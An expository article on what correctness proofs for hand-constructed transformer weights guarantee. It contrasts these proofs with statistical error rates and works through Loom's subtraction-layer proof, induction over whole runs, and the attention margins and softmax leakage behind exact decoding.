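# Provable correctness and probabilistic reliability in neural networks: what a proof about a hand-constructed transformer guarantees

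## Constructed weights, learned weights and two kinds of claim

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Like other neural networks, it consists of a fixed pattern of additions, multiplications and a few simple non-linear steps, together with a large set of numbers, the weights, which determine what function the pattern computes. Usually a training procedure finds the weights by fitting them to examples, and people then test the network to learn how often it errs. Weights found this way are *learned weights*. A person can also work out the weights on paper, or write a program that produces them, such as a compiler that translates other programs into weights. Weights set this way, without fitting anything to data, are *constructed weights*, and people can sometimes prove that a network with constructed weights gives the right output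 on every input in a stated set.

### How a transformer computes

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give the standard definition in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, roughly as follows. The input is a string of *tokens*, which may be single characters or longer pieces of text, from a finite vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of $d$ numbers, its *embedding* $x_i$, the sum of one vector for the token's identity and another for its position.

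The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* first moves information between positions. Every position $i$ computes a query $q_i = W^Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W^K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W^V x_i$, where the matrices consist of weights. The score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. *Softmax* turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

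$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Position $i$ receives the values $v_j$ mixed in those proportions. Another matrix transforms the mixture, and the layer adds the result to $x_i$. Most layers run several of these attention heads in parallel. In a text generator, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each position can use only the values from itself and earlier positions.

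Scores of 10, 0 and 0 give shares of about 0.9999, 0.00005 and 0.00005. Softmax can therefore put almost all of the attention on the highest-scoring position, but never all of it. Theorists often study *hard attention* instead, which reads only the highest-scoring position (or averages over positions that tie), but as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, only softmax is widely used in practice.

After attention, a *feed-forward* step works on each position separately:

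$$\text{ff}(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the step would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant, and the network could not make a yes-or-no decision there.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The program around the network picks a next token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. If the program always picks the token with the highest logit, the process is deterministic. Chatbots often draw the token at random instead, with probabilities that softmax computes from the logits, so the same input can give different outputs even though the arithmetic inside the network has not changed. Anyone stating a theorem about outputs therefore has to specify how the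 program picks tokens.

For a long time, descriptions of the architecture were less precise than this. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) reported that, five years after the invention of transformers, nobody seemed to have published pseudocode for any variant. These details matter for proofs. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that is common in real models, and warn that this rescaling can drastically change what a transformer can compute.

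### Training, and setting weights by hand

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with their correct outputs. A loss function $L(w)$ measures, as a single number, how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *gradient descent* takes a small step the opposite way, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This step is repeated thousands or millions of times, usually on a fresh batch of examples, and the weights are fixed when training stops. The procedure only lowers an average over examples and includes no rule for other inputs. People who inspect the final weights usually cannot tell what rule, if any, the network follows.

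Someone who sets weights by hand starts from a rule and chooses numbers that implement it. vgel.me's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* does this for a very small task, continuing the sequence aabaabaab… The next token depends only on the last two. It is b after aa, and a after ab or ba.

The network has one attention head, no feed-forward step, a context window of five tokens, and vectors of eight numbers. Five of the eight numbers mark the position (a 1 in its slot and 0 elsewhere), two mark the token, and one is scratch space. The key at each position contains only the position marker. The query has 1024 in the slots for the current position and the one before it, so these two positions score far above the rest and softmax gives each half of the attention. The value is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, so the head returns ½ + ½ = 1 after aa and ½ − ½ = 0 after ab or ba. A final projection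 turns a 1 into a high logit for b and a 0 into a high logit for a.

This argument shows, without running the network, that it works on all twelve contexts of two to five tokens that occur in the sequence. Softmax never reaches zero, so the other positions keep some attention, but the scores are so far apart that each position's share is below $10^{-157}$. The same reasoning shows that the network fails on a single a. The head has only one position to read and returns 1, as it does after aa, so the next token is b where the sequence has a. Given bb, which never occurs in the sequence, the head returns −1 and the network still produces a letter. Whether the network "continues the sequence correctly" therefore depends on which inputs count. A claim of correctness needs a *domain*, the set of inputs it covers, and a *specification*, the exact statement of which output is correct for each of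 them.

### From RASP to programs inside language models

Setting every weight by hand quickly becomes impractical, so most of the history of constructed weights concerns tools for constructing them. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to a 1994 method that compiled rules into a network's initial weights before training it, and to exact constructions of recurrent networks in 1995. For transformers, the starting point is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program combines elementwise operations, which correspond to feed-forward steps, with *select* and *aggregate*, which together correspond to an attention head. *Select* builds a table of which positions read from which, and *aggregate* averages the values each position reads. To reverse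 a string of length $n$, a program selects position $n - i - 1$ for each position $i$ and aggregates the tokens.

Weiss and colleagues could read off from such a program how many layers and heads would suffice, for instance two layers with one head each for reversal. They then trained transformers of the predicted sizes rather than specifying the weights themselves. The best of four networks trained for reversal reached 99.99% accuracy on test strings.

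Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler from RASP to weights. Tracr converts the program into a graph of operations, works out which values each operation can take, and translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block from a library. It then assigns the blocks to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the vectors for each variable, and writes out the matrices. They built it for interpretability research, so that researchers could test their explanation methods on networks whose inner mechanism is known. They did not aim to guarantee exact output. Tracr's blocks for numerical functions are piecewise linear approximations, and the compiled models have no layer normalisation.

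In the same year, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) instead put the program in the input, next to the data. The weights act as a processor and stay the same for every program. The processor has one instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts the number at one memory address from the number at another, stores the result, and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough for any computation. One pass through ten layers executes one instruction, and a loop feeds the output back in as the next input.

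Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) later collected the field's scattered techniques in *The Transformer Cookbook*. In January 2026, a survey of compilers, *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), still listed the small scale of the programs and the narrow range of operations as significant limitations. Much larger systems appeared within months. In March, the AI company Percepta used its blog, *Field Notes* (2026), to present a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. In April, Turkcan's *Loom* (2026) increased the number of instructions from one to 22 while reducing the number of layers from ten to eight.

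By November developers were compiling such machinery into *host models*, pretrained language models that receive a constructed component. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two processors, a parallel processor, and a file system, and the processors are all inside small Qwen models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) embeds exact digital circuits in pretrained weights without gradient training. Language models have also begun to write weights themselves. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), they write transformers for 17 tasks, including five-digit multiplication. In the work of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they write small networks of other types from plain-language specifications.

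### Two claims and a weaker one

Let $f_w$ be the function that a network computes with weights $w$, let $D$ be the domain, and let $S(x)$ be the set of outputs that the specification permits on input $x$. A *correctness theorem* states

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad f_w(x) \in S(x).$$

It admits no exceptions, however rare the input. The usual claim about a trained network is statistical. It needs a probability distribution $P$ over inputs and rests on a test with a random sample from $P$:

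$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[f_w(x) \notin S(x)\big] \le e \quad \text{with confidence } c.$$

In words, the network's *error rate*, the probability that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn from $P$, is at most $e$. The confidence $c$ describes the test, not the network. If $c$ is 95%, someone who repeated the test many times, drawing a new sample and calculating a new bound each time, would get a true bound at least 95% of the time.

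The contrast is older than transformers. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) contrasts worst-case analysis, which assumes nothing about the inputs, with the design of algorithms that do well on average under a specific distribution. He warns that the distributional approach can overfit an algorithm to the assumed distribution. Learning theory defines success statistically. According to *Outcome Logic* (2023), a learning program is correct if its result has small error with high probability over the random draw of training examples.

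A correctness theorem over $D$ implies an error rate of zero for every distribution that stays inside $D$. An error bound implies correctness on every input only if $e$ is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. For example, there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of whole numbers with at most ten digits, so an adder with an error rate of one in a million under the uniform distribution can be wrong on $10^{14}$ of them. Those failures may all be of one recognisable kind, such as sums with long chains of carries. Ruling out every failure would require an error bound below $10^{-20}$, which no feasible random sample can support. Neither claim extends beyond its stated scope, which is $D$ for the theorem and $P$ for the error rate.

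Both are also claims about particular weights. The following is weaker:

$$\text{there exist weights } w \text{ such that for every } x \in D:\quad f_w(x) \in S(x).$$

This is a statement of *expressivity*, meaning what an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. For example, a central lemma of Giannou and colleagues states, "There exists a looped transformer architecture that can run SUBLEQ programs." They prove it by constructing one, so the argument applies to the specific network their construction produces. It guarantees nothing about a network with the same architecture but different weights. The lemma also does not address *learnability*, which is whether training reaches suitable weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) constructs transformers that carry out standard learning algorithms, and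 bounds the layers and hidden units that suffice "to implement (though not necessarily learn)" each one. Lindner and colleagues also describe a possibility when they write that training could "in principle" arrive at weights like Tracr's.

### Constructed or learned, proved or tested

Constructed weights usually come with proofs and learned weights with test scores, but this pairing isn't necessary. Turkcan proves Loom's subtraction layer correct for all inputs of a given bit width. On AdderBoard, a leaderboard for tiny transformers that add ten-digit numbers, Papailiopoulos accepts both hand-set and trained networks based on the same 10,010 test sums. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train small controllers by gradient descent, extract discrete controllers from them, and prove that the discrete controllers are exact.

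| | Proved | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Turkcan's subtraction layer in Loom, for all N-bit inputs | The ten-parameter adder on Papailiopoulos's AdderBoard, with 100% accuracy |
| Learned | The discrete arithmetic controllers that Papazov and colleagues extract from trained networks | The string-reversing transformer of Weiss and colleagues, with 99.99% test accuracy |

Constructing a network's weights does not by itself guarantee that the network is correct. One of the 15 networks in the main suite of Bhattacharjee and colleagues computes the day of the week for a given date. The language model that wrote its weights set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off. After the researchers corrected the constant, a check of every date from 1600 to 2399 showed that the network gives the right day for all of them. A finite, repeatable check that covers a whole domain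 in this way is a *certificate*.

A proof can also concern an error rate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) bounds the performance of trained models over all $64^4$ valid inputs, about 16.8 million. Such a bound is a theorem and has no confidence level, but it can hold even if the model gets some of those inputs wrong. A single network can also be partly constructed and partly learned. The LM2 system compiles a trained network into a host model so that the host can reproduce the trained network's calculations exactly, including its mistakes.

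## What a proof by construction shows, step by step

A proof by construction gives a network's weights and then shows by algebra that the network computes the specified function. Turkcan's proof for the subtraction layer in Loom takes about half a page and uses little more than school arithmetic. The rest of Loom is much larger, and most of it has no proof.

### A computer in eight layers

Loom is a looped transformer that, like the 2023 machine of Giannou and colleagues, takes its program as part of its input and executes one instruction per pass. Its whole state is a single table of numbers, with 155 rows and 1,024 columns by default. The first 32 columns are scratch space, the next 64 store one 8-bit number each, and the remaining 928 store one instruction each. Part of the scratch space holds the program counter, the address of the next instruction. Loom halts when the counter reaches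 zero.

Loom represents a bit of 0 as −1 and a bit of 1 as +1, which makes it easy to test whether two addresses are equal. The dot product of two ten-bit addresses is 10 if all the bits agree and at most 8 if any differ. An attention head can therefore find the column with a given address, and one ReLU with a threshold of 9.5 can recognise a given instruction code. This test would fail with zeros and ones, because the dot product of 1111111111 with any other address would equal that address's dot product with itself.

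Suppose the next instruction is to add 1 to a memory cell that contains 5. The first layer finds the instruction and copies it to the scratch space. The second reads the 5, identifies the instruction as an increment, and places a −1 beside the 5. The third follows pointers, a step that an increment does not need, and restores the two numbers to exact bits. The fourth computes 5 − (−1) = 6, and the fifth writes the 6 to memory. The sixth adds 1 to the program counter and works out whether to jump. The seventh selects the next address, and the eighth removes small numerical errors.

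All 22 instructions use the same subtraction. An addition subtracts the negated number, and a copy subtracts zero. Turkcan therefore needs only one arithmetic layer. Giannou and colleagues used three: one to flip the bits of the number being subtracted, one to add 1, and one to add the result to the other number. Because every instruction uses Turkcan's single layer, a mistake in it could break any of them.

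### Proposition 1

Let $a$ and $b$ be two $N$-bit numbers in two's complement, the usual way of storing signed numbers, in which the top bit counts negatively. In three bits, 010 is 2, 011 is 3, and 111 is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1. Number the bits from 0 to $N-1$, starting with the most significant, and write $\hat a_j$ and $\hat b_j$ for the ±1 versions of bit $j$. For each bit $i$ of the result, the layer first forms a partial difference:

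$$D_i = \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} (\hat a_j - \hat b_j)\, 2^{N-2-j}$$

Each bracket is −2, 0 or 2, and each weight is half the place value of its bit, so each product is −1, 0 or 1 times that place value. $D_i$ is therefore the difference between the two numbers after each is shortened to its last $N-i$ bits and read as a non-negative integer. Let $P = 2^{N-1-i}$ be the place value of bit $i$. The shortened numbers lie between 0 and $2P-1$, so $D_i$ is an integer between $-(2P-1)$ and $2P-1$.

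Six ReLU units then receive these inputs:

$$z_1 = D_i + P + 1,\quad z_2 = D_i + P,\quad z_3 = -D_i,$$
$$z_4 = -D_i - 1,\quad z_5 = D_i - P + 1,\quad z_6 = D_i - P$$

The layer combines their outputs into the result bit:

$$r_i = 2\big[\text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2) + \text{ReLU}(z_3) - \text{ReLU}(z_4) + \text{ReLU}(z_5) - \text{ReLU}(z_6)\big] - 3$$

Proposition 1 is that for all $N$-bit inputs, $r_i$ is bit $i$ of $a - b$, encoded as −1 or +1.

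The proof rests on one identity. For an integer $t$, $\text{ReLU}(t+1) - \text{ReLU}(t)$ is 1 if $t \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Each pair of units is therefore a switch. The first pair gives 1 exactly when $D_i \ge -P$, the middle pair when $D_i \le -1$, and the last pair when $D_i \ge P$. Together they divide the range of $D_i$ into four intervals:

| $D_i$ | $D_i \ge -P$ | $D_i \le -1$ | $D_i \ge P$ | $r_i$ |
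|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-(2P-1)$ to $-P-1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $-P$ to $-1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $0$ to $P-1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $P$ to $2P-1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

It remains to show that these are the right bits, which Turkcan states without spelling out the argument. Bit $i$ of $a-b$ depends only on the remainder of $D_i$ after division by $2P$, and the bit is 1 when that remainder is at least $P$. If $D_i$ is negative, add $2P$ to get the remainder, which is the same as borrowing from the next column in ordinary subtraction. The first interval then becomes 1 to $P-1$, where the bit is 0, and the second becomes $P$ to $2P-1$, where it is 1. The other two intervals need no borrow, and their bits are 0 and 1.

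For 2 − 3 in three bits, the inputs are 010 and 011, or (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, +1). They differ only in the last bit, which contributes $(-1-1)\cdot\tfrac12 = -1$ to every partial difference, so $D_0 = D_1 = D_2 = -1$. For the top bit, $P = 4$ and the six ReLU units output 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so $r_0 = 2(4 - 3 + 1) - 3 = +1$. With $P = 2$ and $P = 1$, the value −1 again falls in the interval from $-P$ to $-1$, so the other two bits are also 1. The result is 111, which is −1.

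### The premises

The proof uses four premises:

- The inputs are exact, so every $\hat a_j$ and $\hat b_j$ is −1 or +1.
- Every $D_i$ is an integer. This follows from exact inputs, and the ReLU identity needs it.
- The layer computes with real numbers. An actual processor rounds.
- The word length $N$ is fixed. Both inputs and the result have $N$ bits, so the result can differ from $a-b$ by a multiple of $2^N$. In eight bits, −128 − 1 comes out as 127.

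Integers are needed because a feed-forward step made of ReLU units computes a continuous function, while a yes-or-no answer has to jump from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues therefore build comparisons as ramps, which are exact on either side of the slope and wrong on it, and they warn users to keep inputs off the slope. In Loom, each ramp is one unit wide and lies between two neighbouring integers, so an integer never lands on the slope.

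A small error can also flip an output bit completely, rather than leave its value on the slope. Suppose an 8-bit Loom computes 0 − 0, but the top bit of the number being subtracted arrives as −1 + 1/64 instead of −1. That bit has weight 64 in $D_0$, so $D_0$ becomes −1 instead of 0. The formula then gives a top bit of 1 while the other seven bits stay 0, so the layer returns 10000000, which is −128. Every bit of that answer is exactly −1 or +1, so later cleaning of the values can't reveal the mistake, and an instruction that jumps on negative numbers would now jump. It therefore matters that Loom's third layer restores the operands to exact bits before the subtraction.

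The proposition also concerns a formula, which still has to be implemented correctly in the weights. A transformer layer adds its output to the existing vector, so Loom needs $4N$ units to clear the old operands, in addition to the $6N$ that subtract. Proposition 1 does not cover these $4N$ units, but clearing can be done exactly. Yang and colleagues point out that $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$ for every number $x$, so a feed-forward step can subtract whatever value is already there.

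### From one step to a whole run

A correct subtraction is only part of an instruction, and an instruction is only one step of a program. Proofs about whole runs use induction. Let $s$ be a state of the machine, $\text{next}(s)$ the state that should follow it, $E(s)$ the table that encodes $s$, and $F$ one pass through the network. Suppose that for every valid state $s$,

$$F(E(s)) = E(\text{next}(s)) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{next}(s) \text{ is again valid.}$$

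The table is right at the start. If it is right after $t$ steps, it is right after $t+1$. So it is right after any number of steps:

$$F^t(E(s_0)) = E(\text{next}^t(s_0))$$

Papailiopoulos observes in *Can You Train a Computer?* that a network that correctly executes one instruction of the one-instruction language SUBLEQ for any memory state can run any program that fits in its memory. Such a network has no errors to accumulate over a run, whereas a network with an independent error rate of one in a thousand per step would complete only about 37% of thousand-step runs without an error.

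*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) gives a complete proof of this kind for a transformer with one layer and one attention head that simulates a Post machine, a simple computer with an internal state and a queue of symbols. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue. A fixed rule $\delta$ takes that symbol and the current state and gives the symbol to append and the next state. In the transformer, each token is a pair of a symbol and a state, and the context window of $s$ tokens serves as the queue. Li and Wang claim that, for every $i$, the $i$-th token $v_i$ is $(\sigma_i, q_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th symbol added to the queue and $q_i$ is the machine's state at that moment.

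The claim holds by definition for the tokens of the prompt, and the network appends filler symbols until the window is full. For later tokens, assume the claim holds up to token $i$. The positional encoding gives the oldest token in the window the highest attention score, and hard attention reads only that token, so the head fetches $\sigma_{i-s+1}$. The newest token supplies $q_i$. The feed-forward step contains $\delta$ as a lookup table and outputs $\delta(\sigma_{i-s+1}, q_i)$, which is $(\sigma_{i+1}, q_{i+1})$ by the definition of the machine. The claim therefore holds for token $i+1$.

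The hard part of such a proof is usually finding an invariant, a statement that stays true from step to step. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer outputs only the latest change to a Turing machine's tape at each step and reconstructs the tape from the list of changes. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) does something similar for a machine with random-access memory. The transformer logs every change to memory, and the invariant is that a cell's current content is the value in the latest record with its address, or 0 if there is no such record.

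Loom shows how a single step can break an induction. Its FIND instruction searches memory for a value and returns the slot where it occurs, which requires that the value occur exactly once. If the value is in slots 3 and 5, the attention head returns an equal mixture of their binary addresses, 011 and 101. In the two positions where the addresses differ, the mixture is 0, which doesn't encode either bit value. Turkcan's compiler assumes that the values are unique and doesn't check. The instructions that read or write through a pointer require that it lead to an existing memory slot. In the default configuration, an 8-bit pointer can take 256 values but there are only 64 slots, so three quarters of the possible pointers violate this condition. Once a program violates either condition, the induction proves nothing about any later step, even if every later instruction meets its own conditions,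 so a proof about a whole run has to cover the program as well as the weights.

### How much of Loom has a proof

| Part of Loom | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Subtraction formula, any word length | Proof |
| Subtraction with 8-bit numbers | Check of all $2^{16}$ = 65,536 pairs of inputs |
| Each of the 22 instructions | 42 tests, including overflow and boundary cases |
| Instructions with several writes or interacting heads, such as SWAP | 19 tests |
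| Compiled C programs | 50 tests, with runs of up to 1,000 instructions |
| The network on a programmable chip | One increment, from 5 to 6 |

Loom passed every test. The check of all 8-bit pairs overlaps with the proof, but each can catch errors that the other would miss. Testing all 65,536 pairs would probably reveal a slip in the algebra. The proof covers 32-bit numbers just as easily, and those have $2^{64}$ pairs, too many to test.

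No comparable check is possible for a whole instruction, because the 64 memory cells alone have $2^{512}$ possible contents. Each stage would need its own proof, showing that the first layer fetches the right instruction, that the second prepares the right operands for all 22 instructions, that the fifth writes to the right cell, and so on. Giannou and colleagues go through the full cycle this way for their single instruction. Turkcan describes the corresponding layers of Loom in detail, but the paper's only other proposition gives the number of table rows and network parameters. Loom's layers differ from those of the 2023 machine, so the earlier proof does not apply to them.

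Turkcan also wrote an interpreter that executes the compiled instructions without the transformer, and its results matched the transformer's on every tested program. This is good evidence that the weights are correct, but weaker evidence that the C compiler is, since a compiler fault would affect both in the same way. The demonstrations include a Sudoku solver and a game that needs about 500 passes per tick. According to Turkcan's project page, the enemies in a playable level of Doom run on the interpreter, so they provide no evidence about the transformer.

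Turkcan suggests that building layers like Loom's into a perception model could guarantee that safety-critical rules are executed correctly. The proof doesn't yet support this, because any such rule would also depend on fetching, routing, memory access and branching, which have been tested in Loom but not proved correct.

### Some weights, these weights, or one set for every size

Theorems about constructed transformers also differ in how they treat the size of the input. Let $C(w, N)$ mean that the network with weights $w$ is correct on every input up to size $N$. The weakest kind of theorem states that for every $N$ there exist weights $w$ such that $C(w, N)$ holds. A stronger kind gives a procedure $G$ that produces the weights from $N$, and states that $C(G(N), N)$ holds for every $N$. The strongest kind gives a single $w$ and states that $C(w, N)$ holds for every $N$.

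A proof that suitable weights exist can be of little use if no method can find them. One example is the task of reading a row of $n$ ones and answering whether the $n$-th computer program, in some fixed numbering, ever halts. No algorithm can do this for all $n$. But for each $n$ the answer is either yes or no, so either a network that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. Suitable weights therefore exist for every length, even though there is no general method for finding them. For this reason, Yang and colleagues ask theorists to state how hard the weights are to compute, and would prefer a procedure whose running time grows only with a power of $\log N$.

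*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) allows a different transformer for each input length. According to the paper, it is hard to say whether this is practical, because nobody has scaled inputs to arbitrary length, so it is unclear whether longer inputs keep requiring larger models. Running any of these transformers still requires its parameter values, and the paper notes that one can add the condition that a Turing machine generate them from the input length.

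Most constructed computers come with a procedure for producing the weights, even when the theorem begins with "there exists". Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Giannou, stresses that its weights are explicit and that anyone can inspect every matrix. Brösamle's main theorem is also worded as an existence claim, but the appendix specifies a network for each word size $w$, with $2w+6$ layers, three heads per layer and vectors of $9w+62$ numbers. For 64-bit words, the network has 134 layers and vectors of 638 numbers. Brösamle also proves that every intermediate value in this network is a whole number no larger than 131, so a suitable floating-point format represents them all exactly. The formula for Loom's subtraction layer works for any number of bits $N$, but weights built for 8-bit numbers must be replaced to subtract 9-bit numbers.

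When a proof uses explicit weights, it matters exactly which weights the theorem covers. Accounts of the 2023 machine differ even on its depth. The lemma gives ten layers, Papailiopoulos's later essay gives nine, and Turkcan's project page reports a 13-layer description and a 10-layer implementation.

Fewer constructions use a single set of weights for every input length. According to Li and Wang, earlier transformers that could imitate any Turing machine needed either more precise numbers or longer vectors for longer inputs. Li and Wang's transformer keeps all its weights fixed, and only its positional encoding changes, by an explicit formula, when the context window grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also keeps the weights fixed, but repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs.

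*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) constructs a three-layer transformer that decides parity, meaning whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Neither its weights nor its positional encoding depends on the input length $n$. An earlier two-layer construction depended on $n$ only through its positional encoding, which marked position $i$ with the number $i/n$ and so had to be reset for longer inputs. When the paper appeared, it was still an open question whether a single layer could recognise parity with vectors of fixed dimension, even if the weights may differ for every input length.

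## Exact decoding: how approximate internal values give an exact output

Loom's subtraction layer needs inputs that are exactly −1 or +1, but softmax mixes a little of every memory cell into each value it reads. The goal of a proof about a softmax transformer is therefore usually *exact decoding*, which means that the network outputs the token the specification requires at every step, even if its internal values are slightly off.

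Exact decoding depends on the *margin*, the gap between the right token's logit and the highest logit among the wrong tokens. Suppose the margin is $m$ with perfect arithmetic, and approximation shifts each logit by at most $\varepsilon$. At worst, the right token's logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and its closest rival's rises by $\varepsilon$, so the program still returns the right token whenever $2\varepsilon < m$.

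A construction needs a margin every time an attention head reads from memory, as well as at the output. If the wrong cell gets the highest score, the head returns that cell's contents, and the error can be as large as the numbers in memory.

### A lookup with a fixed margin

A constructed computer has to fetch the contents of a given memory address. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes how Percepta's transformer does this with keys and queries of only two numbers each, and Yang and colleagues give the same recipe in their *Cookbook*. Address $j$ has the key $k_j$, and a lookup of address $i$ uses the query $q_i$:

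$$k_j = (2j,\; -j^2), \qquad q_i = (i,\; 1)$$

The score is their dot product, and completing the square shows where it peaks:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The term $i^2$ is the same for every key, so only the distance between $i$ and $j$ affects the ranking. For $i = 7$, addresses 5 to 9 score 45, 48, 49, 48 and 45. The right address always scores $k^2$ more than an address $k$ places away, so it leads its neighbours by 1 however large the memory is.

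The second number of the key must be $-j^2$. If it were $j^2$, the score would be $2ij + j^2$, and every lookup would select the largest address. A copy of Tzamos's post in a public code repository omits the minus sign, but the accompanying text describes the quadratic term as a penalty on wrong addresses, so Tzamos evidently meant $-j^2$.

The lookup also tolerates an inexact query. If the address is $i + \delta$ instead of $i$, the correct cell's margin over the nearer neighbour falls from 1 to $1 - 2|\delta|$, so that cell still has the highest score as long as $|\delta| < 1/2$.

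Two records with the same address get the same score. If a program has written to address 7 twice, both records score 49, and hard attention that averages ties returns the mean of the old and new values. To get the latest value, Yang and colleagues add a small term that favours later positions, such as $-1/p$ for the record at position $p$. This term differs by only about $1/p^2$ between neighbouring positions, so the latest record's lead in score can shrink as the run gets longer. Brösamle avoids the problem by replacing scores with an exact comparison, in which a query reads the latest key that matches it bit for bit, or zero if there is none.

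### How much softmax leaks

Now replace hard attention with softmax, and multiply all scores by a constant $s$, the sharpness. A cell $k$ places from the target gets $e^{-sk^2}$ times the target's share of the attention. There are at most two cells at each distance, so the combined share of all wrong cells, relative to the target's, is at most

$$2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-sk^2}$$

At $s = 1$ this bound is 0.77, and the target may get only 56% of the attention. At $s = 10$ the bound is about 0.00009. Almost all of this comes from the two adjacent cells, because cells two places away contribute less than $10^{-16}$. A longer memory adds only smaller terms, so the bound holds for any memory length.

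How much harm the leak does depends on what the cells contain. If they hold bits encoded as −1 and +1, the retrieved value is off by at most 0.00018. If they hold whole numbers, rounding is sure to recover the right one only if no two cells differ by more than about 5,500, since a very large number in a neighbouring cell can shift the retrieved value by more than one half. Large numbers are harmless, however, when each cell $j$ contains the number $j$ itself, because the nearest cells hold nearly the same number. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error is then at most $\tfrac32 e^{-s}$, or 0.00007 at $s = 10$, and uses such a list to turn the averages that attention computes into counts.

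If we know only that every wrong position scores at least $\gamma$ below the correct one, the guarantee is much weaker. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses the general bound for this case: the softmax and hard-attention shares of $n$ positions differ by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. For a million positions and $\gamma = 10$, the bound is 91, which is useless because two sets of shares can never differ by more than 2. The quadratic lookup has a much stronger guarantee because its scores fall so steeply away from the correct position.

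Other schemes really do leak more as the input grows. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, study a head that should read only the first symbol of a string. The first position has score $c$ and all the others have score 0, so the first position's share is

$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

With $c = 10$, the first position gets half of the attention when there are about 22,000 positions and 2% when there are a million. Chiang and Cholak also describe a deliberately flawed network in which the other positions contribute values too. It classifies a 1 followed by more than about 22,000 zeros as a string that starts with 0. They fix this by multiplying the scores by $\log n$. The first position then gets more than half of the attention at every length, even with $c = 1$.

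A designer who knows the maximum length $N$ can also fix the sharpness in advance. Yang and colleagues show in the *Cookbook* that a sharpness of $\log(8N)/\gamma$ keeps the error in a retrieved bit to at most ¼. For a margin of 1, that is 9.0 for a thousand positions and 15.9 for a million, so handling many more competitors takes only a moderate increase in sharpness.

Tiny margins are harder to handle because the required sharpness is inversely proportional to the margin. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) examines addresses encoded with sine waves. With a single frequency and 1,000 positions, the right address scores only 0.00001 higher than the next best, so raising that lead to 10 would take a sharpness of a million. Extra frequencies can widen the margin. The *layer-norm hash* rescales the vector $(j, 1, -j, -1)$ to a fixed length, which lets a network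 look up position $j$ even when it has only computed $j/n$ and $1/n$. But in a lookup of position 100, the correct dot product is only about 0.00000002 larger than the one for position 99, and the margin shrinks with the fourth power of the position.

The Turing machine in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* uses this hash with hard attention, which needs only a positive margin. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that converting such a construction to softmax would require weights that grow polynomially with context length.

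Loom's ten-bit addresses have a margin of 2, which Turkcan multiplies by a sharpness of 10. Ten addresses differ from the right one in a single bit, and together they get about 0.00000002 times as much attention as the right one. Loom's heads also contain a deliberate tie. The column with the program counter matches itself and the next instruction equally well, so each gets half of the attention, and the feed-forward weights compensate for the halved values.

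In a computer's finite number format, the leak can disappear. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, in the format it assumes, a gap of at least 256 makes softmax equal to hard attention bit for bit. The proof relies on tiny numbers rounding to zero, so it does not carry over to exact real numbers.

### Parity and shrinking margins

For some functions, a large class of transformers cannot have a fixed margin. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that in a softmax transformer with fixed weights, bounded position codes and suitably smooth operations, changing one of $n$ input symbols changes any output by at most a constant times $1/n$. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so the scores for "odd" and "even" must get closer together as strings get longer.

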